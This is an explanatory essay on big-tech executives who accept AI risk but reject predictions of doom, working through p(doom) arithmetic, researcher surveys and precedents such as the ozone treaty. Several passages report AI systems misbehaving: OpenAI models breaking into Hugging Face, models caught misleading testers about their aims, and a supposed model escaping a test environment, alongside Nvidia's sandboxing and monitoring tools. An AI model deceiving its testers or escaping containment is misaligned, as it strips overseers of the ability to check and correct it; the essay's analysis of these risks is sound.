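# Big-tech executives who accept that AI is risky but reject predictions of doom

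## The executives, their companies and the terms used

Several current and former leaders of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia say that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) carries serious risks, in some cases to humanity as a whole. But they reject the prediction that it will probably end in catastrophe, and their companies keep building it. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the companies' own guidance for 2026, which adds up to between $585 billion and $595 billion of capital spending at Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone.

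Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on the most advanced AI, is perhaps the clearest case. In January 2026 he warned in the BBC interview *Mustafa Suleyman, Artificial Intelligence pioneer* (2026) that AI without the right ethical safeguards could grow powerful enough to overwhelm humanity. Two months later he told his staff that he had come to Microsoft with "an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work (Nadella and Suleyman, *Announcing Copilot leadership update*). By November he was "really, really nervous" about AI that improves AI (Abhijith, *Really, really nervous*, 2026), while Microsoft kept adding AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to Windows.

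Demis Hassabis of Google sounds more hopeful. In an August 2026 note to colleagues, quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), he wrote of "a pivotal moment in human history" and looked forward to a new age of discovery. But he said a good outcome depended on people getting the next steps right.

An executive can believe without contradiction that AI is dangerous and still worth building, provided people can manage the danger. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these executives have an argument that people can manage it, or just a way of talking that suits companies with a lot of AI to sell.

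Nine people, with their posts in late 2026:

| Person | Company | Role | How the company earns money from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai | Google | Chief executive of Google and of its parent company, Alphabet | Advertising in Search and YouTube, cloud computing, paid access to its Gemini models |
| Demis Hassabis | Google | Chair of Google DeepMind, chief scientist of Alphabet, head of Isomorphic Labs | As above, plus drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs |
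| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Chairman and chief executive | Cloud computing, Copilot subscriptions, a stake in OpenAI |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft | Chief executive of Microsoft AI | As above |
| Andy Jassy | Amazon | Chief executive | Cloud computing through Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | Founder, chief executive until 2021; now co-chief executive of the start-up Prometheus | As above; Prometheus is a separate business |
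| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Chief executive | Chips that other companies use to train and run AI |
| Eric Schmidt | Google | Former chief executive (2001–2011) | As for Google |
| Bill Gates | Microsoft | Co-founder, chief executive until 2000 | As for Microsoft |

Hassabis's post is the one readers of older articles are most likely to get wrong, because it changed on August 5, 2026. Until then he ran Google DeepMind, the lab that builds Gemini. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he gave up the chief executive's title and day-to-day management that day. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over operations and the development of Gemini, and he reports to Pichai. Hassabis's statements about risk before that date were therefore made while he was the manager responsible for Google's models. He now speaks as a scientist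 and strategist who still has influence over them.

The change came at a bad time for Google. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and rivals had hired away senior researchers. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day after 27 years at the company to co-found a research firm, Discovery Loop. According to Nolan, Dean told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company gives his team room to make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Dean was explaining a career move, not accusing anyone, but the financial pressure he described applies to every serving executive in the table.

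Suleyman's job also narrowed in 2026. In March, Nadella moved Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to another executive and left Suleyman to concentrate on superintelligence and the company's most advanced models. In his message to staff, Nadella treated superintelligence as a business plan as well as a research goal. He wanted models that would have "real product impact" and lower the cost of running Microsoft's services. In the same paragraph he credited Suleyman with keeping human control at the centre of the work. Suleyman and Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg in 2010, and Google later bought it, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*.

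Bezos is the exception, because his main AI venture is now outside Amazon. He and the scientist Vik Bajaj run Prometheus, which builds AI for engineering. *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI* (宇航猿, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a talk the two men gave in November 2026, puts the start-up's value at $41 billion and its staff at about 250. Bezos said in the talk that the Prometheus system takes under 12 hours to produce designs, such as those for a valve or a radio device, that used to take ten to twenty engineers six to nine months. He therefore has a financial interest in AI through both Amazon and Prometheus.

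### How the companies make money from AI

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out computing power, which companies need in large amounts to train or run AI models. It is the largest cloud provider, ahead of Microsoft and Google. Its revenue grew 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income rose 55% to about $18 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI*. But Amazon as a whole reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion, meaning that it spent more cash, including on investment, than it took in.

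Google sells cloud computing too, but it can also put AI into products that already have enormous audiences. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion for the first time in 2025. Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI* reports that Search grew 17% and the cloud business 48%, and says Pichai presented the results as evidence that AI strengthens the company's existing business. This was an open question for investors, because chatbots that answer questions directly could have drawn people away from Search and its advertisements. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Pichai's announcement of the reshuffle, cited in Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

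Microsoft earns money from AI in several ways. It sells Copilot to businesses as an addition to its office software; GeekWire put the number of paying users at 15 million in March 2026. It also owns a stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and sells OpenAI computing power. Early in 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion in future cloud contracts, according to Oninvest's *"Staggering" $660 billion in AI spending by bigtechs has heightened market anxiety*. That is about $280 billion. If OpenAI slowed down sharply, whether by choice or because a law required it, Microsoft's business would suffer.

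Nvidia earns money from the other companies' spending. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, points out that rapid AI development helps Nvidia sell chips, and that more security against misbehaving AI agents would also raise demand for them. Nvidia had just released such a security product. One part of it, OpenShell, confines agents to an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks. Another part, Sentry, runs on Nvidia's own processors, watches the agents from outside and can cut off one that tries to leave. Huang's commercial interest therefore does not require him to deny every danger, but it gives him a reason to dislike any limit on how much computing AI developers may use.

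Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy by the end of October 2026, with Alphabet alone above $1 trillion, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). A halt in AI development would also leave companies paying for buildings and power they could not fully use, so one would expect their leaders to oppose it whatever they privately believed about the danger. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but their rejection of doom is weak evidence about the risk, and their case depends on the reasons they give.

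### The vocabulary

People in the field often summarize their view of the danger as a single number, *p(doom)*, their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable collapse. The estimate is a judgment, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Two estimates are comparable only if they cover the same event over the same period and make the same assumptions about how people will respond. Speakers often leave one of these unstated.

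*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Some definitions are looser. Cyprus Mail (2026), for example, describes it as a stage at which computers could show intelligence comparable to that of humans "across a broad range of tasks". A system might reach that stage well before it could do nearly all mental work, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may only be defining it differently. Hassabis wrote in August 2026 that he felt AGI was "close at hand".

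Superintelligence goes further than AGI. An AGI that did every office job about as well as a competent person would not be superintelligent. The difference matters for risk because people may be able to check the work of a system that equals them but not of one that far exceeds them. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, which can confuse readers of recent American documents.

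A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so a frontier model from 2023 is unremarkable in 2026. *Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. It is separate from ability, because a model can understand what its users want and still pursue something else. The more capable such a model is, the bigger the problem.

### The hazards and the two outer positions

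When executives speak of "risk", they may mean any of several hazards. One is misuse, where someone uses AI to make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack that they could not have managed otherwise. Another is loss of control, where AI systems act against people's intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. A third is economic disruption, where AI takes over work faster than workers and institutions can adapt. A fourth is concentration of power, where the few who control the strongest systems gain lasting power over everyone else.

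Loss of control used to be a largely theoretical worry, but small cases now exist. Hong describes several incidents with AI agents in 2026, including a break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. An Nvidia vice president said that the new safety platform could have stopped the break-in if AI labs had been using it when they tested their models. An incident like this is far from a threat to humanity, but it does show an AI system going where its makers had not meant it to go. Suleyman's worry about AI that improves AI relates to the same hazard, since each generation of models could speed up the next and leave people less time to check what they had built.

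Only some of these hazards could plausibly kill everyone. Mass unemployment would be terrible, but it wouldn't count as doom in the sense of p(doom), whereas an engineered pandemic or a superintelligence beyond human control might. An executive who says that AI carries "serious risks" may therefore mean hazards that could kill everyone or only lesser ones. People also judge the hazards separately. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said in an October 2026 interview that existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future) deserve to be taken seriously, but he rejected forecasts that AI will eliminate jobs on a mass scale (Kanchwala, 2026, *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*).

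Some people are more pessimistic than the executives and think catastrophe is likely unless the world takes drastic action. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, comes close to this position. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, and urged the leading companies to slow their largest training runs. One in three is less than likely, and Turner added that the outcome depends on what people do next, but few people would accept such a high risk of death. Wanting to slow down does not by itself put someone in this group, since Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also called for a slower pace that autumn, and his company builds frontier models.

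Other people deny that the hazard exists. In a September 2026 post that Hong quotes, President Donald Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". Huang talks about extinction in much the same way. In July he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", and in September he told CBS News there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030.

Huang's zero and Turner's one in three cover different periods. If Turner's risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the chance would be about 4% each year and roughly 15% by the end of 2030. The 2030 figure would be lower if the risk grew as AI improved, but no sensible distribution would reduce it to zero, so the two men disagree about the size of the risk as well as its timing. Huang differs from Trump on safeguards. He called safety "paramount" in the CBS interview and said that development should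 go as fast as it can, "but not faster than we should".

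## What it means to accept the risk and reject doom

Huang can call safety "paramount" and extinction "complete nonsense" because rejecting doom is not a single belief. Someone who rejects it may mean any of these things:

- The hazard is real, but people will correct course before it becomes a catastrophe.
- The dangerous systems are still a long way off.
- People can manage the hazard with ordinary tools, such as testing, regulation and legal liability.
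- Talking about doom does harm, whatever the true risk.
- AI development should not slow down.

The claims about doom talk and slowing down are separate from estimates of the danger. Someone could put the risk of extinction at 20% and still think that frightening the public makes a sensible response harder, or that a slowdown in one country would let a less careful country take the lead.

The other claims don't imply one another either. A person who expects dangerous AI only in the 2070s may doubt that anyone will be able to control it. Another may expect it next year and trust governments to correct the problem in time with an extraordinary tool, such as a treaty. Ordinary tools may also be good enough but fail because nobody uses them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 survey of 272 experts, points out that other dangerous industries rely on mandatory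 standards, enforcement and liability, and that comparable arrangements for AI are "nascent or absent".

If slowing down is one way people might correct course, then an executive who opposes every slowdown makes correction less likely and has less reason to expect it.

Hassabis has held some of these claims without the others. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI only work when most nations agree to them, which "seems to be very difficult for the world to do", so he did not take correction for granted. In a *WIRED* interview the same year, summarized in Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society*, he named existential risks that kept him up at night but said that "today's AI systems" did not warrant a pause. By September 2026 he was more open to slowing down. Amodei had proposed pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of frontier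 AI so that safeguards can keep up. Hassabis wrote that the "direction is correct", though the details needed work, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His earlier objection was to pausing over the systems of 2025, so he could change his mind about slowing down without changing his estimate of the danger.

### Uncorrected and overall risk

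Anyone who says that people will correct course is relying on two probabilities, and speakers often give only one of them, or neither. *Uncorrected risk* is the probability of catastrophe if nobody changes course in response to the danger. *Overall risk* is the probability of catastrophe after allowing for the chance that people respond in time. The formula is:

overall risk = uncorrected risk × probability that correction fails

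Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if people don't correct course, and there is a 10% chance that they won't. The overall risk is then 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, or 4%. A person with these beliefs can truthfully say that AI is extremely dangerous and that catastrophe is unlikely. Pichai reasoned in roughly this way, though without figures, on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025 (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*).

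But 4% is a lot when the catastrophe is extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation (the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability). By the same arithmetic, a 4% risk amounts to more than 320 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

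The answer also depends heavily on the 90% chance of correction. If that chance is 80%, the overall risk doubles to 8%. The figure also has to be the chance of correction in the cases where AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe, which are probably the hardest to correct. If people always cope in the 60% of cases where AI would have turned out fine anyway, but only three times out of four in the dangerous 40%, they still cope 90% of the time on average. Yet the overall risk is then 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. Someone who is confident because humanity has coped with earlier technologies may be generalizing from the easy cases.

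Some apparent disagreements shrink once it is clear which risk a person means. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to the notes in Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Someone who accepted that uncorrected risk but thought correction was 90% likely to succeed would put the overall risk at 7%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, also made his warning conditional, beginning it with "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

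For the MIT survey, researchers asked experts in late 2025 to judge 24 kinds of AI risk under two assumptions. One was that organizations and governments carry on with their existing practices, and the other was that they make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if practices stay as they are. With the extra efforts, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 remained above 5%.

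Catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so these are not estimates of extinction, but they show how much the experts expected a moderate response to help. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, according to a chart in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). This risk stayed above 10% even with the extra efforts, so the experts thought those efforts would remove little more than half of it at best, whereas the 4% in the worked example assumed that correction removes nine-tenths. Governments could do more than the "pragmatic" minimum, so an executive who expects correction to work that well presumably has something stronger in mind, and should say what it is.

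### What "non-zero" commits a speaker to

In 2023 Hassabis publicly accepted the possibility of extinction by signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The statement calls for making that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But he has avoided saying how large he thinks the risk is. In early 2024 the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* asked for his p(doom). According to a blogger's near-verbatim record in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he said it was "nonsense to put a probability on it" because the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree, so nobody knows. He added, "What I do know is it is non-zero, that risk". He wanted people to research it carefully and not wait until "the eve of AGI happening".

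Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave much the same answer two and a half years later, in August 2026. "It's not zero," she said, and "Anything beyond that is just me guessing" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

Taken literally, "non-zero" rules out only the view that AI poses no danger. It is compatible with all the estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which range from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher.

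Hassabis's actions put loose limits on his estimate of the risk. He signed the 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. That ranking would be absurd if he thought the probability was one in ten billion, because the expected loss would be less than one life, so by signing he implied a far higher probability. He also continues to build frontier models, which implies that he thinks the risk is low enough, or that people can reduce it enough, for the work to be worth doing. Alternatively, he may think that rivals would do it anyway, and less carefully. Someone who has to decide whether to train the next model is relying on a rough estimate, whether or not he states it.

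Disagreement among experts is not a good reason for giving no estimate either. Scribner reports that in August 2026 Hinton put the risk at 10% to 20% while telling CNN that anyone who offers such figures is "really just making a wild guess". He evidently thinks a rough estimate is better than none. If Hassabis had no idea whether to believe Hinton or LeCun, he could average their estimates. The midpoint between LeCun's 0.01% and 15%, the middle of Hinton's range, is about 7.5%, which is still a substantial risk.

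In September 2026, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, a level he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

### What AI researchers think

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents to the newest survey of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A researcher doesn't need a high p(doom) to take this view. A 4% risk of extinction could be enough, and so could worries about cyberattacks or jobs.

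The best-known large survey of AI researchers' probability estimates is already three years old. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues collected predictions for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question, which 1,321 of them answered, asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

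The question did not tell researchers to ignore what people might do about the danger, so most of the answers are presumably estimates of overall risk. If so, the typical researcher in 2023 was about as worried as the imaginary person who put the uncorrected risk at 40% and was 90% confident that it would be corrected. AI has changed a great deal since then, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon".

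For the 2026 paper, Harvard researchers put a similar question to the audience of a public event, but added a note that AI development would continue "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%. The paper lists several possible explanations for the gap between 16.2% and 50.5%, including the audience's choice to attend an event about existential risk, so the gap may not simply reflect the difference between overall and uncorrected risk.

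Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey. He declined because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only about one in seven invitees replied, so if many sceptics stayed away for the same reason, the published figures are too high. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't directly show what the people who didn't reply think.

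In summer 2024, University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% gave priority to existential risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "Our survey suggests not". The survey measured which risks worry researchers most, and its results are compatible with the 5% median, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

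Expertise in building AI may not be the expertise that matters most for judging existential risk. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Neither executives nor their critics can settle the matter by pointing to a majority of researchers.

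### Three hard cases

Huang's "0% chance" applies to the world ending in 2030, so at most he is claiming that the danger is some way off. That would not show that development can safely continue at full speed, because a company might build a system in 2029 that people lose control of in 2032. Huang and the MIT experts could also both be right about the same period, since a disaster could kill a million people without ending the world.

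Gates calls the risks of AI "manageable", but the word doesn't specify who will manage them. A risk is manageable if somebody could control it. That suggests a low overall risk only if somebody also has the power and a reason to act. The experts in the MIT survey gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. The MIT researchers add that any single developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. Relying on companies to manage the risks therefore assumes that they will accept this disadvantage, while relying on governments assumes laws that may not exist yet.

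Ibrahim's refusal to give an estimate is harder to classify, because she rejects much of what people who dismiss doom usually say. She said it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk", so she does not think that such talk does more harm than good. She also warned that without efforts to reduce the risks and invest in the benefits, "we're ending up exactly where we don't want to go", so she seems to think the risk would be high without them. She did not say how likely those efforts are to succeed. If she can't put a number on that, she could still say what test result or incident would persuade her that they were failing, and what Google should do then.

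## The argument that rising risk will make humanity act

Ibrahim did not say how likely people are to reduce the risks in time. Pichai has given a reason to expect that they will. He thinks that the worse the threat looks, the harder people will work together to remove it.

### Pichai's answer to Lex Fridman

Pichai made the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025. Fridman, a computer scientist who interviews researchers and executives, said that his own p(doom) was about 10% and asked for Pichai's. Pichai gave no number. He said that in his experience of running a company, people who all have a reason to work toward the same goal "can pretty much achieve anything". He admitted that humanity is much harder to organize. But he thought that if p(doom) were really high, everyone would eventually unite to lower it, and people would make more progress against the danger. He called this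 a "self-modulating aspect" of the problem.

He must have been using p(doom) here for the uncorrected risk, since the overall risk already allows for people's response.

The transcript contains his next sentence twice, with different wording, because the episode opens with a highlight from the same answer. In the highlight, Pichai says he is optimistic, "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In the full conversation, he says he is optimistic and adds, "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Taken literally, the two versions contradict each other. According to a note at the top, a human produced the transcript and it may contain errors.

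The version from the full conversation is probably closer to what he meant. In both versions, he goes on to say "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", and the "but" only makes sense if he has just admitted that the risk is high. He may have started to say that his optimism didn't mean he thought the risk was low, then changed the sentence halfway through.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) removed the difficulty by replacing the highlight's words "that doesn't mean I think" with an ellipsis, which left Pichai saying flatly that the underlying risk was "pretty high". This is a fair guess at his meaning, but readers couldn't tell that it was a guess. Okemwa's *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom* took the trimmed quotation from Axios and put it under a headline saying that the probability of doom is "pretty high". The headline is a worse mistake, because it turns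 Pichai's remark about the uncorrected risk into an estimate of the overall risk, which he was optimistic about.

The summary service getAbstract also misattributes Fridman's 10% to "the speakers", as though Pichai had agreed to it. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista correctly attributes the figure to Fridman and notes that Pichai did not name one. IGotOffer's *Sundar Pichai, Google CEO, Warns of a “Fairly High Risk”* puts quotation marks around words Pichai didn't use.

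PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site, gives the most elaborate version of the argument. It attributes to Pichai a four-stage mechanism in which fear leads to awareness, then international cooperation, then faster safety research and finally lower risk. It also cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, Covid-19 vaccines and nuclear treaties in support of his optimism. Pichai's answer about p(doom) contains no stages and no historical examples. Anyone judging his argument has to fill in the missing steps, but Pichai did not state them himself.

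### The steps in the argument

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The danger becomes visible as it grows.
2. Once people see the danger, they agree that they must act.
3. Their agreement leads to action that works.
4. The action comes before the damage is irreversible.

All four premises have to be true. In the earlier example, a 90% chance of correction reduced a 40% risk to 4%. Suppose instead that each premise has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance of correction is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, and the overall risk is almost 14%. For the risk to be 4% again, each premise would need about a 97% chance of holding.

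People may not see the danger until they have taken a step they can't undo. Axios notes that engineers testing language models have repeatedly caught them trying to mislead people about their aims. A model that did this well would look safe when it was most dangerous, and its developers might learn the truth only when they could no longer shut it down. Pichai himself told Fridman that AI is advancing so fast that its ceiling isn't clear, and that it can improve itself. If he is right, a lab's model could become unmanageable between two rounds of tests.

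One reply is that weaker systems come first, and they are bad at hiding their misbehaviour. The engineers did catch the models, and the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face came to light without doing lasting harm. A series of small failures like these could alarm people well before a large one. This reply is good if strong systems fail in similar ways to weak ones. But developers train their models not to repeat the misbehaviour they notice, so the misbehaviour that remains may be the hardest to notice. Visible incidents could then become rarer while the danger grew.

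Even a visible danger may not bring agreement, because people can read the same incident in opposite ways. If a model escapes from a test environment and the company finds out and fixes the problem, one person may take this as proof that companies are losing control, while another takes it as proof that ordinary safeguards work. Unease about AI is common. In *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), an interview for the podcast *Hard Fork*, a host cites a May 2026 *New York Times* poll in which about 35% of people said AI was mostly bad and 16% said it was mostly good. But someone who thinks AI is bad because it will take their job may want retraining or unemployment benefits, neither of which would make a superintelligence easier to control.

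Still, few companies can train frontier models, and few governments have authority over those companies, so an agreement among a small number of people could cover most of the danger. It wouldn't need the whole of humanity, though Pichai's wording suggests it would.

Those few companies and governments are also competing with one another, which is the main reason to doubt that agreement would lead to effective action. Vice President JD Vance, quoted by Axios, did not know whether the American government could stop an out-of-control AI. If the United States paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might come under the power of Chinese AI. Companies face the same problem. On *Hard Fork* in March 2023, the hosts asked Pichai whether Google would join a proposed six-month pause in training the largest models. When one of them pointed out that he could email his engineers, Pichai asked what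 that would achieve if others carried on, and said there was no effective way to pause without governments.

Competition matters less if the danger threatens the winner too. Suppose the American and Chinese governments both believed that a superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it. Neither would then expect to gain by building one first, and each would have a reason to hold back as long as it could check that the other was doing the same. But if each believed that it could control its own system and that only the other side's was dangerous, fear would make it race harder. So Pichai's argument works if people fear losing control of AI, but not if they fear a rival's AI.

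The argument may itself cause delay. It relies on people becoming alarmed, but anyone who believes it has less reason to be. Ministers who expect the world to unite once the danger is plain can all leave the difficult legislation until then. Pichai came close to inviting this response in April 2023, when he said in an interview covered by Fortune (2023) that he felt optimistic because, "compared to any other technology, I've seen more people worried about it earlier".

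Kevin Roose, a host of *Hard Fork*, had already raised this problem with Pichai that March, saying that Pichai seemed to be telling people to be concerned while also saying that their concern made him less concerned. Pichai replied that the way to get things wrong is by not worrying about them. He similarly told Fridman that people have to think actively about the risks and work very hard on them.

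This is a reasonable defence, but it changes the argument. If correction happens only because people work hard at it, then confidence in correction should depend on how hard they are working now. Pichai can affect that more than almost anyone. Without waiting for humanity to become aligned, he could publish more of what Google knows about its models' dangerous abilities, or say what evidence would make him stop training a larger one.

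Fridman liked the argument and added that people could also destroy themselves without AI, and AI might help prevent that, so a fair comparison would be between p(doom) with AI and p(doom) without it. Pichai agreed. The comparison is sensible, but neither offered a figure for p(doom) without AI. If Fridman's 10% is right for AI, AI would have to remove about ten percentage points of other existential risk to offset it, which is possible only if those other risks are at least about that large.

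### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how much the self-modulating idea could achieve if it were true. Let *r* be the uncorrected risk, and suppose that the chance of correction is also *r*, so that people facing a 90% danger have a 90% chance of averting it. The chance that correction fails is 1 − *r*, and multiplying the two gives:

overall risk = *r*(1 − *r*)

Now suppose people perceive only half the danger and respond to what they perceive. The chance of correction falls to *r*/2, and the overall risk becomes *r*(1 − *r*/2).

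| Uncorrected risk | Overall risk if people perceive all of it | Overall risk if they perceive half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 21% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 21% | 45.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 49.5% |

If people perceive the whole danger, the overall risk is no higher when the uncorrected risk is 90% than when it is 10%. The overall risk peaks at 25%, when the uncorrected risk is 50%, because the danger is then serious but alarms people only enough to give them an even chance of averting it. Pichai spoke of an "irony" in the way high risk leads people to correct it. The second half of that column shows how this would work, with the overall risk falling as the uncorrected risk rises.

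The irony disappears if people perceive only half the danger. The overall risk then keeps rising with the uncorrected risk, and is about 50% when the uncorrected risk is 90%. More generally, if the uncorrected risk is *r* and people perceive a fraction *k* of the danger, the overall risk is *r*(1 − *kr*), which stops rising when *r* reaches 1/(2*k*). This is below 100% only if *k* is greater than one half, so in this model a growing danger can make people safer only if they perceive more than half of it.

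People could plausibly perceive only half of the danger. If the danger doubled every year and governments acted on year-old evidence, they would be responding to half the current danger. The arithmetic is the same if people perceive the whole danger but are only half as good at averting it.

The model is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how the chance of correction depends on the size of the danger, and there is no particular reason why the two should be equal. People might do almost nothing until a disaster and then a great deal. The model also leaves out time, so a response that comes a year early counts the same as one that comes a day late. Still, it shows that Pichai's argument can be partly right without being very comforting. Even when people perceive the whole risk, a rise in the uncorrected risk from 10% to 30% more than doubles the overall risk, from 9% to 21%. Further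 increases reduce the overall risk only after the uncorrected risk passes 50%.

### Ozone, the year 2000, climate change and pandemics

The best precedent for Pichai's argument is the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, when 24 countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. Every country has now joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. In 2022 scientists assessing the ozone layer for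 the United Nations expected it to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic.

All four premises held for ozone. Governments even signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole. But they had advantages that governments facing AI may not have. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. The largest, DuPont, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them and could hope to sell the replacements. By comparison, OpenAI alone accounted for 45% of Microsoft's future cloud contracts in early 2026. Ozone loss was also slow and reversible, so a response 13 years after the first warning still came in time.

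The year-2000 repairs were a different kind of success. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide on fixing them, including about $100 billion in the United States, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. There was some support for this view, since countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less and also had few serious failures. It is hard to know how much of the spending was necessary.

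The Y2K repairs needed no treaty. A bank that fixed its own computers protected itself, whether or not its competitors fixed theirs, so competition encouraged the repairs. Everybody also knew what the fault was, how to correct it and the exact deadline. None of this is true of superintelligence. Researchers have no reliable method of alignment that a company could pay to install, and nobody knows the deadline.

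Pichai himself compared AI to climate change. In the March 2023 interview, he said that both affect everyone, which gave him hope that "the collective will come over time to tackle all of this responsibly". A week later, in *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up and be more clear*, Meyer (2023) replied that "Crises don't just sort themselves out" and that humanity "is most definitely not solving the climate emergency".

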